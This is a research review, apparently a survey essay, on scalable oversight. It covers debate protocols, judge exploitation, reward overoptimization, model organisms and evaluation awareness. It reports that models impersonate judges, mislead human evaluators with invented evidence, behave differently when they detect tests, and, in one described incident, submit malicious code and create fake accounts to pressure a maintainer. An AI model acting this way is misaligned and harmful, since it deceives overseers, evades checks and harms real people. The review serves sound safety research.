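| Subject | People's accuracy after debate | AI judge's accuracy after debate | Debate's lead over consultancy with people | Debate's lead over consultancy with the AI judge |
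|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories | 88% | 76% | 10 points | 22 points |
| COVID-19 claims | 70% | 71% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Little-known technologies | 58% | 79% | 9 points | 2 points |

An AI judge's accuracy is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on a human's. AI judges were less accurate than humans on the hidden stories, about as accurate on COVID-19 and more accurate on the technologies. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the AI judge can already answer the question without help. Michael and colleagues warned that a model might have memorized their stories in training, since the texts are public, but the AI judges of Khan and colleagues scored only 48% without help, so they probably had not. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have been trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates, which would make them worse judges than their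 knowledge suggests.

The AI judges were no more reliable for comparing protocols. With human judges, debate led consultancy by 9 or 10 points in all three studies, as it did in Michael and colleagues' debates between people. The close match may be partly luck, given the sample sizes. With AI judges, the lead ranged from 2 to 22 points.

Even if the averages had always pointed the same way, they would not establish a bound for other debates. For example, a person might judge plain arguments correctly 90% of the time and rhetorical ones 50% of the time, while an AI judge might score 80% and 70%.

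| Share of rhetorical arguments | Person | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 78% |
| 80% | 58% | 72% |

In the first set of debates, the AI judge's score seems to be a cautious estimate of how well a person would do, but in the second set it is too high. The score is a lower bound on human performance for every mix of arguments only if the AI judge does no better than people on each kind of argument.

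To test this, people and AI models would have to judge the same transcripts of debates with known answers. Each transcript would need several human judges, because one person's verdict is a poor guide to how often people would be right. All the judges should answer the question before reading the debate, so that researchers can compare people and models that started out equally ignorant. The transcripts should include some arguments written to mislead people and others written to mislead the AI judge. If people did worse than the AI judge on even one kind of argument, the lower bound would fail for debaters trained to persuade people, because training could lead them to use mostly that kind.

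## Do results with fixed models survive training against the overseer?

Training changes the mix of answers and arguments that a judge sees, because whatever the judge approves of becomes more common. A judge's accuracy on a fixed model is therefore a poor guide to how well its verdicts would work as a reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 39% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong and misleading. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and all of the misleading ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

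| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 89% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 91% | 79% |
| 40 | 47% | 95% | 42% |
| 80 | 1% | Over 99% | 1% |

At first the model improves, because training removes the plainly wrong answers. But misleading answers get slightly more reward than correct ones, so the model eventually gives those instead, and its reward rises throughout. With a judge that treated misleading answers like any other wrong ones, the same training would have made the model right almost every time. Yet the two judges would be hard to distinguish in a test on the untrained model, where this judge would have scored 90% and the original scored 89%.

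Training can also make a judge more accurate, for instance by teaching the model to set out its answers more clearly. Accuracy during training may therefore be higher or lower than accuracy on a fixed model. The fixed-model result only puts an upper limit on the accuracy we can guarantee, as with the invented method that scored 90% on today's model and 40% on one trained against it.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

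Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict those picks. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

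They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. With both, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve was

gold score = d × (α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit and β is how fast that benefit wears off. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 samples, drops to 0.75 with about 22,000 and returns to zero with about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d in the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it still fit with up to 60,000.

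For the gold score to fall, the proxies must have made errors that weren't simply random, such as overrating unusual answers. If their errors had been independent of quality and had followed a bell curve, as quality did, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy score would have been real. That share would have been half if the errors varied as much as quality. The gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never have fallen.

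The gold model makes this a restricted setting too. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the labeller it imitates, but not the gap between the labeller and the truth. If a model learned to exploit people's mistakes, their approval could keep rising while quality fell. Researchers still use this design, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which has a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

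### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judgement directly. They trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They could read the story or run the program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

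| Task and source of reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely improved. The trained story model cited invented evidence that people found more convincing, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied on small tests of their own. Its faulty programs could pass all of these tests, even though the model had no access to them. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

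The story results may be largely due to how the training worked. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, 2026) reports, from an inspection of the code, that each story was cut short, and that in 86% to 88% of examples the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. Neither it nor the model being trained could usually determine which answer was right, so better arguments were almost the only way to raise the reward.

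Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect on programs.

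*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable way to represent a weak overseer, but it does not justify withholding the story from the model being trained, because a superhuman AI is supposed to know the answer even though its overseer may not. The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about models that could earn rewards by being right, and the programming experiment is better evidence.

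### Training with an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a test of whether an opponent can protect a judge during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics and kept a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

One model plays both sides of the debate. It writes a solution as Alice, then reads that solution as Bob and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution. A third version checks Alice's answers against the correct ones instead of using a judge, which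 gives an approximate ceiling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or about 45%. But the ceiling comes from a single run, and if its true value were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. The statistics also treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point lead look more certain than it is.

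Comparing peak performance understates the benefit of debate. As in weak-to-strong training, a developer without correct answers could not tell when to stop training, and the timing matters much less with debate.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 72 of those and 24 of the 25 wrong ones is right 73% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because it accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, 96%. A judge that accepts 60 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.54. The judge's MCC declined steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much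 longer under debate.

The baseline declined because the model found tricks that work on any problem. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Gains in the judge's reward also carried over to new problems better than gains in the reward for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the model could learn to use a trick everywhere even if it works on only a few training problems.

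### The critic can exploit the judge too

The positive result depends on the word limit, which keeps Bob from winning by length alone. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without it. Bob has the advantage of moving second, like a player in Matching Pennies who sees the other's coin before choosing. He can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that withstands any critique.

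Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and declared that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because confirming them brought him no reward. Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob in principle, since they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer.

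A developer could adopt the same limit, so it is part of the protocol, not an artifact of the experiment. But the researchers could see accuracy collapse only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would notice a critic that won nearly every debate, but might miss one that won slightly too often.

Other variations show how much depends on the details:

- **A weaker judge.** When the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, the baseline failed quickly. Debate helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate before the standard judge.
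- **A fixed critic.** In preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than the baseline.
- **Two solutions side by side.** Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions might seem easier than judging one, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.
- **A critic that learns from correct answers.** Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.
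- **A model told to give wrong answers.** Alice started far less accurate, but training overrode the instruction and her peak accuracy was similar to normal.

### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and co-authors, in which critics learned to exploit the judge. Wells and co-authors trained one model both to propose and to criticise mathematical solutions, which a weaker judge then assessed. In the longer version of the experiment, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

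The solutions nevertheless kept improving, and with the weaker judge they became more accurate than in a version without a critic. This is possible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones. If critics lower these rates to 20% and 5%, the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to about 43%. But a correct solution still earns four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct solutions.

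Both experiments show that debate training can improve answers, but their results differ on what happens to the judge. Several differences in design could explain this.

| Feature | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Nearly mastered before training |
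| Debaters' hidden reasoning | No such limit | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Critique | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last word | Bob, or Alice in the version with a reply | Always the critic |

Kenton and colleagues think the difference in results is mainly due to the difficulty of the problems. When the proposer gets nearly everything right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win only by misleading the judge. They think this also led the other team to limit the model's reasoning, which artificially weakened it. The shorter critiques could explain the difference just as well, since their own critics overwhelmed the judge when critique length was not limited. Neither team varied these features one at a time, and the other experiment's main results come from a single random seed.

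### Labels that nobody trained on

The kind of mistakes a judge makes can matter more for training than the number. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 study of five pairs of models, the critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. In the three pairs where debate improved the labels, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 points less often than in consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. The researchers consider this the more useful improvement because accepting a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

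They describe debate as a source of reward labels, but they did not train a model on those labels. Their critic could agree with the proposer and had not learned from winning or losing. The trained critics stopped agreeing, and in the experiment by Wells and co-authors the judge came to reject far more correct solutions. The low rate of wrong rejections may therefore be due to the untrained critics rather than to debate.

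### Selecting answers instead of training

Best-of-n sampling can stand in for training and takes less compute. Khan and colleagues used it to make their debaters more persuasive. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, published in 2026 by the research group Arcadia Alignment, applies it to both sides of a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker judge scored each solution after reading each of its critiques. The method assumes that the critic picks the critique that lowers a solution's score most, and that the proposer then picks the solution with the highest remaining score.

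The researchers can vary the strength of selection without drawing new samples. If the judge ranks N answers from worst to best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the answer with rank r is

(r ÷ N)^n − ((r − 1) ÷ N)^n.

With 50 answers, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Adding 20 rebuttals to every critique brought the cost to about $500 per question, so the main experiments used only 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

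Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on programming and proofs, even as the score rose. Adding an ordinary critique reduced the damage, and using the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference. According to a follow-up comment on the post, extra critiques helped mostly because averaging the judge's score over many of them made it more reliable, not because any one critique was decisive.

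The Arcadia team's null result conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, in which a fixed critic did no better than none. One explanation is that best-of-n selection treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a fixed critic's blind spots on one problem and exploit them on the next. Only a critic that keeps learning can respond to that. But the studies also used different tasks, and the best-of-n debaters could not reason before writing. The Arcadia team does not consider its result conclusive and suggests that training the critic may matter only under stronger selection.

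Selection can also only pick from what the model already writes. If a misleading argument appears once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning can find such an argument over thousands of attempts and then make it common. The Arcadia team argues that a protocol must succeed under best-of-n selection to succeed in training, but that this is not enough. The second claim is well supported, but the first is doubtful, because a critic might start out useless and become helpful only through training.

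Gao and colleagues found some support for using selection in place of training. For a given rise in the proxy's score, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning had broadly similar effects on the gold score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. However, that comparison involved one model and a fixed reward, whereas in a debate the reward changes as the opponent learns.

### Overseers with known flaws

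Researchers rarely know in advance which errors an overseer will make, so an experiment based on the party game Codenames programmed them in. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. With six good words and four bad ones, a flawless overseer can calculate the score exactly.

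The researchers wrote three flawed overseers. One ignores two of the good words, one ignores two of the bad words, and one underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 2 to get high ratings from each overseer under three protocols. In direct scoring, the overseer estimates the score alone. In consultancy, the model lists the words it is aiming for, and the overseer decides whether the program would guess them all. In the critique protocol, a second model also names bad words that the program might guess first.

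In some runs, the model earned extra reward whenever the flawed overseer rated it higher than a flawless one would. The table gives the average true score without and with this bonus, in that order.

| Overseer | Direct scoring | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Ignores some good words | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Ignores some bad words | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
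| Underestimates some bad words | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

Consultancy makes up for an overseer ignoring good words, because the model names the ones that matter. Critiques also make up for ignored bad words. Neither protocol corrects an overseer that misjudges a word even when somebody points to it. How the researchers wrote the overseers determined which protocol repairs which flaw, so training only showed them how much damage the remaining flaws could do.

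The overseer's estimate reflected little of the damage. With direct scoring and an overseer that ignored bad words, the bonus lowered the estimate only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73. Ordinary training had left much of the flaw unexploited, so a good result without the bonus would have been weak evidence about a model that exploited it more fully. Such a bonus brings an experiment closer to the worst case that a lower bound requires, but researchers can calculate the bonus only where they know the right answer.

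A simple search over random clues exploited the flaws more than the trained models did at a similar strength of optimization. The researchers suspect that the search took advantage of noise in the program's measure of similarity. A best-of-n result can therefore overstate or understate the damage from training.

### Which results kept their sign

A result about stories hidden from the judge has also survived training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win arguments about QuALITY stories made judges more accurate. An attempt to train debaters in 2023 had produced no significant improvement. The next table compares the 2024 result and the others with their counterparts without reinforcement learning.

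| Result without training | Result with training | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate helps a judge who cannot see the story | Judges became more accurate in 2024, but not significantly in 2023 | Yes, in the later study |
| A critic helps some weaker judges who can see everything | Answers improved and the judge held up with a word limit, but accuracy collapsed without one | Only with the limit |
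| A critic exposes wrong solutions without discrediting more correct ones | Critics persuaded the judge to reject many correct solutions in the experiment by Wells and co-authors | No |
| Rebuttals make no measurable difference to the judge | They made no difference with the standard judge but helped a weakened one | Only with the standard judge |
| Under best-of-n selection, a fixed critic does as well as an optimized one | Debate beat the baseline with a critic that trained alongside Alice, but not with a fixed one | No |

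These pairs differ in their models and tasks as well as in training, so training may not have caused every reversal. The baseline of Kenton and colleagues is cleaner evidence, because the judge and the kind of problem stayed the same while the judge's verdicts became less reliable. In the debate results, the finding that a critic can help has held up better than findings about how the critic behaves or how strong it has to be. A critic in a static test has not been trained to win, so its honesty and usefulness can both change once training rewards winning.

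## Does a model made to misbehave, or one that knows it is tested, show what a deployed model would do?

Waiting for training to produce a dishonest model is slow and unreliable, so many researchers make one by telling or training a model to misbehave. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait so that they can test methods on it. Researchers can learn about deployed models from such experiments only if the misbehaviour they induce resembles the kind that arises on its own. They can avoid this problem by testing the model that a developer plans to deploy, but that model may recognise the test and act differently outside it.

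### Whether honesty pays

Most debate experiments score a protocol by the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a protocol can score well this way without providing any oversight. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed the model would therefore have been right more than 90% of the time, but would also have believed it if it had lied.

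Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares two conversations about the same question:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A positive ASD means that the model scores higher by being honest than by lying. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0.

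How often a model would then be honest depends on how closely it pursues its score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest modelling the chance that it argues for the truth as

e^(ASD/β) ÷ (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where β is small for a model that responds strongly to reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the chance is about 57% if β is 1 and about 95% if β is 0.1.

In a test of the measure on 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because a consultant who could talk with the judge was better at misleading it.

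To measure p(false), researchers have to tell a model to argue for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, therefore rest on the assumption that current models can simulate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". If a model with its own reasons to lie could raise the judge's confidence in the wrong answer to 0.85 instead of 0.6, and nothing else changed, the ASD would fall from 0.29 to −0.06 and the protocol would reward lying.

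The measured ASD is an upper bound if real liars are at least as persuasive as instructed ones and honest models are no more persuasive than they were in the test. The assumption about liars is plausible, since the model that Kenton and colleagues told to give wrong answers sometimes revealed the instruction. The assumption about honest models is less certain, because greater ability could make them more persuasive too.

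### Does failure on a model organism carry over?

Researchers mostly use trained organisms to test whether a method can detect or remove a hidden trait. If a method fails on an organism, we can infer that it would also fail on a model that developed the same trait naturally only if the planted trait is at least as easy to find. One argument that it is easier is that short, concentrated training on a single behaviour leaves an obvious trace in a model's internal activity. Success on an organism carries over only if the planted trait is at least as hard to find as the natural one, so both inferences can hold only if the two are equally hard to find.

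In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how hard a quirk is to detect depends heavily on how researchers train it into the model. They used seven training methods to make 61 small models, of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which makes it unlikely that differences in detection came from how often the quirk appeared.

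One detection tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An AI investigator used the oracle's answers to guess an organism's quirk. Some organisms learned from preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer. Others learned by distillation, imitating the outputs of an existing organism.

| How the organism got its quirk | Correct identifications |
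|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk built into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from an organism trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Building the quirk into the original training comes closest to how a trait might arise by itself, and it produced some of the organisms that were hardest to interpret. This supports the claim that methods that fail on ordinary organisms will also fail on natural cases, and undermines the claim that success carries over too. But a method that fails on a distilled organism might still work on a natural case, because nobody knows whether distilled organisms or natural cases hide traits better.

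Attempts to make model organisms more realistic also had inconsistent effects. Researchers often mix unrelated examples into the training data so that the quirk leaves a weaker trace. In eight comparisons with the oracle, this made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two cases, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also varied with the quirk, the detection tool and the base model.

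If a natural trait resembled one of the constructions in the table, the oracle would lead to a correct identification about 6% to 41% of the time on average. But that resemblance is a strong assumption, because deception in a large model could be quite unlike a preference for Italian food in a tiny one. Szablewski and colleagues also expect traits that a model acquires earlier in training to be harder to detect.

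### Damaged and fragile organisms

A method might also fail on an organism because training has damaged the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 organisms that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. The organisms' chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means an AI judge could not tell it from the original's. Retraining with preference pairs repaired much of this damage.

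Wang and colleagues then re-examined 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). If losing general knowledge hides traits, a tool that fails on a damaged organism could still succeed on an undamaged deployed model.

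This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that realistic training makes quirks harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues varied how realistic the training was, while Wang and colleagues measured how normal the resulting model was, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Wang and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between how normal their own model organisms were and how much they revealed of the biased medical reasoning they had learned. Models that had kept more medical accuracy revealed more of a racial bias, but models that had kept more chat quality revealed less of a gender bias. These are correlations, so damage to the models may not have caused the differences.

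A method that removes a trait from one model made to misbehave may not even work on another. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other ways. Researchers can sometimes reduce the misbehaviour by finding a pattern of internal activity that accompanies it and removing that pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a pattern found in a model trained on insecure code increased misbehaviour in a model trained on bad medical advice, although both had started as the same model. Removing the second model's own pattern reduced its misbehaviour.

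Planted traits may also be unusually fragile. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) examines a desirable planted trait. Other researchers had trained a model to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less prone to self-interested harm in test scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy trained it further on harmless, unrelated examples, and at the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

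If planted bad traits are just as fragile, a method may appear to remove one when any further training would have had the same effect. Experimenters can check for this by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of harmless training. A method's failure to remove a fragile trait would be more informative than its success, as long as traits that arise naturally are at least as durable.

### Predicting an agent's choices

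Studying the model that a developer intends to deploy avoids artificial traits, but researchers then have to predict its behaviour in one environment from its behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far they can do so. Their main result makes four assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, called its world model, and it chooses whatever that model predicts will do best.
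- The agent is grounded, which means that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where researchers observed it.
- Researchers can observe the agent's own measure of success, which runs from 0 to 1, and have seen the results of every decision.
- The new environment differs in a known way, because something fixes one or more variables at particular values.

Under Theorem 1, researchers can rule out a decision in the new environment if and only if some alternative has a higher expected success under every world model that fits the data. To check, they use the observed results for cases where the variables already had their new values. For all other cases, they assume that the alternative always fails and the decision in question always succeeds. If the alternative still has the higher expected success, the agent will not choose that decision. The calculation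 is the same as for the invented developer's uncheckable tasks, except that the unknown quantity is what the agent believes.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level without the drug. Treatment A worked for all of them and treatment B for half. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level.

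| | Successes observed at the new level, as a share of all patients | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Treatment B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |

The preference gap is the success the AI expects from one treatment minus the success it expects from the other. The lower bound on A's advantage over B is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lower bound on B's advantage over A is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. We could rule out a treatment only if one of these bounds were above zero. Neither is, so the AI might choose either treatment, even though A succeeded twice as often as B in the cases researchers observed at the new level.

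Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the data. Under one, A would help 80% of the new patients and B would help 20%. Under the other, A would help 40% and B 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A, and one with the second would choose B.

A more familiar environment would settle the matter. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, A's lowest possible success rate would exceed B's highest. Observing the agent under several known changes can also tighten the bounds. Weaker assumptions loosen them:

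| What researchers assume | Lower bound, A over B | Lower bound, B over A |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs may differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a stand-in for health that registers success in at least 90% of healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's stand-in may have no connection with health | −1 | −1 |
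| The AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 is what researchers would have without any data.

The same calculation applies if the variable that changes is whether the model is being tested. When researchers have observed only tests, the share of cases that already had the new value is zero, so every lower bound is −1 and good behaviour in the tests does not rule out any decision in deployment. Researchers could get a better bound by assuming that being tested does not affect what the model expects to achieve, but they would then be assuming that the problem does not exist.

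### Different models with the same test results

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the model is competent or that anyone knows its goals. It assumes that tests cover a limited set of interactions, that models can respond to cues associated with testing, and that two possible models behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test of behaviour can tell those two models apart. Repeating the tests would not help, because both models would give the same results again.

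He illustrates this with agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another behaves safely when it sees guardrails but otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass every test. An agent that means to be safe but has never learned to find its way without guardrails might also pass, so the problem does not require any intention to deceive.

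The proof is short because the assumption that two such models exist already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when it saw explicit signs of a test and to behave differently in less obvious conditions. This shows that such models can exist, but neither the proof nor this deliberately trained model organism shows how often ordinary training would produce the dangerous kind.

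The two results are compatible. Bellot and colleagues assume a competent agent with a known goal, which sometimes lets them rule out a decision. Santos-Grueiro allows for models with different goals. When the goal could be anything, Bellot and colleagues' bounds also fall to −1.

Santos-Grueiro's framework also gives a bound that researchers could use. Let I be the amount of information, measured in nats, that everything the model sees contains about whether it is in a test or in deployment. If both are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

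√(2 × I).

If the available cues let a model guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is being tested or deployed, I is about 0.02 and its rates of misbehavior in the two settings differ by at most 20 percentage points. If it can guess correctly only 51% of the time, they differ by at most two points, so a model that never misbehaved in an unlimited number of such tests would misbehave in no more than 2% of deployments. Even 2% could be far too high for a system that acts millions of times.

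Researchers would also have to know that they had not overlooked a cue that distinguishes tests from deployment. Even if their own best attempt to tell the two apart succeeds only 51% of the time, the model might do better. Their success rate gives a lower bound on the information available to the model, but the formula requires an upper bound.

### What models conclude about their tests

Hiding signs of a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures.

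Three months later, an AISI evaluation showed that beliefs about being tested can also make behaviour worse. AI agents with internet access made 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges, and AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

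*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

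Mythos 5 may have behaved badly because it mistook real people for part of a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

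A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can therefore make it misbehave more or less. Unless researchers know which, they can't treat how much it misbehaves in a test as an upper or lower bound on how much it would misbehave in deployment.

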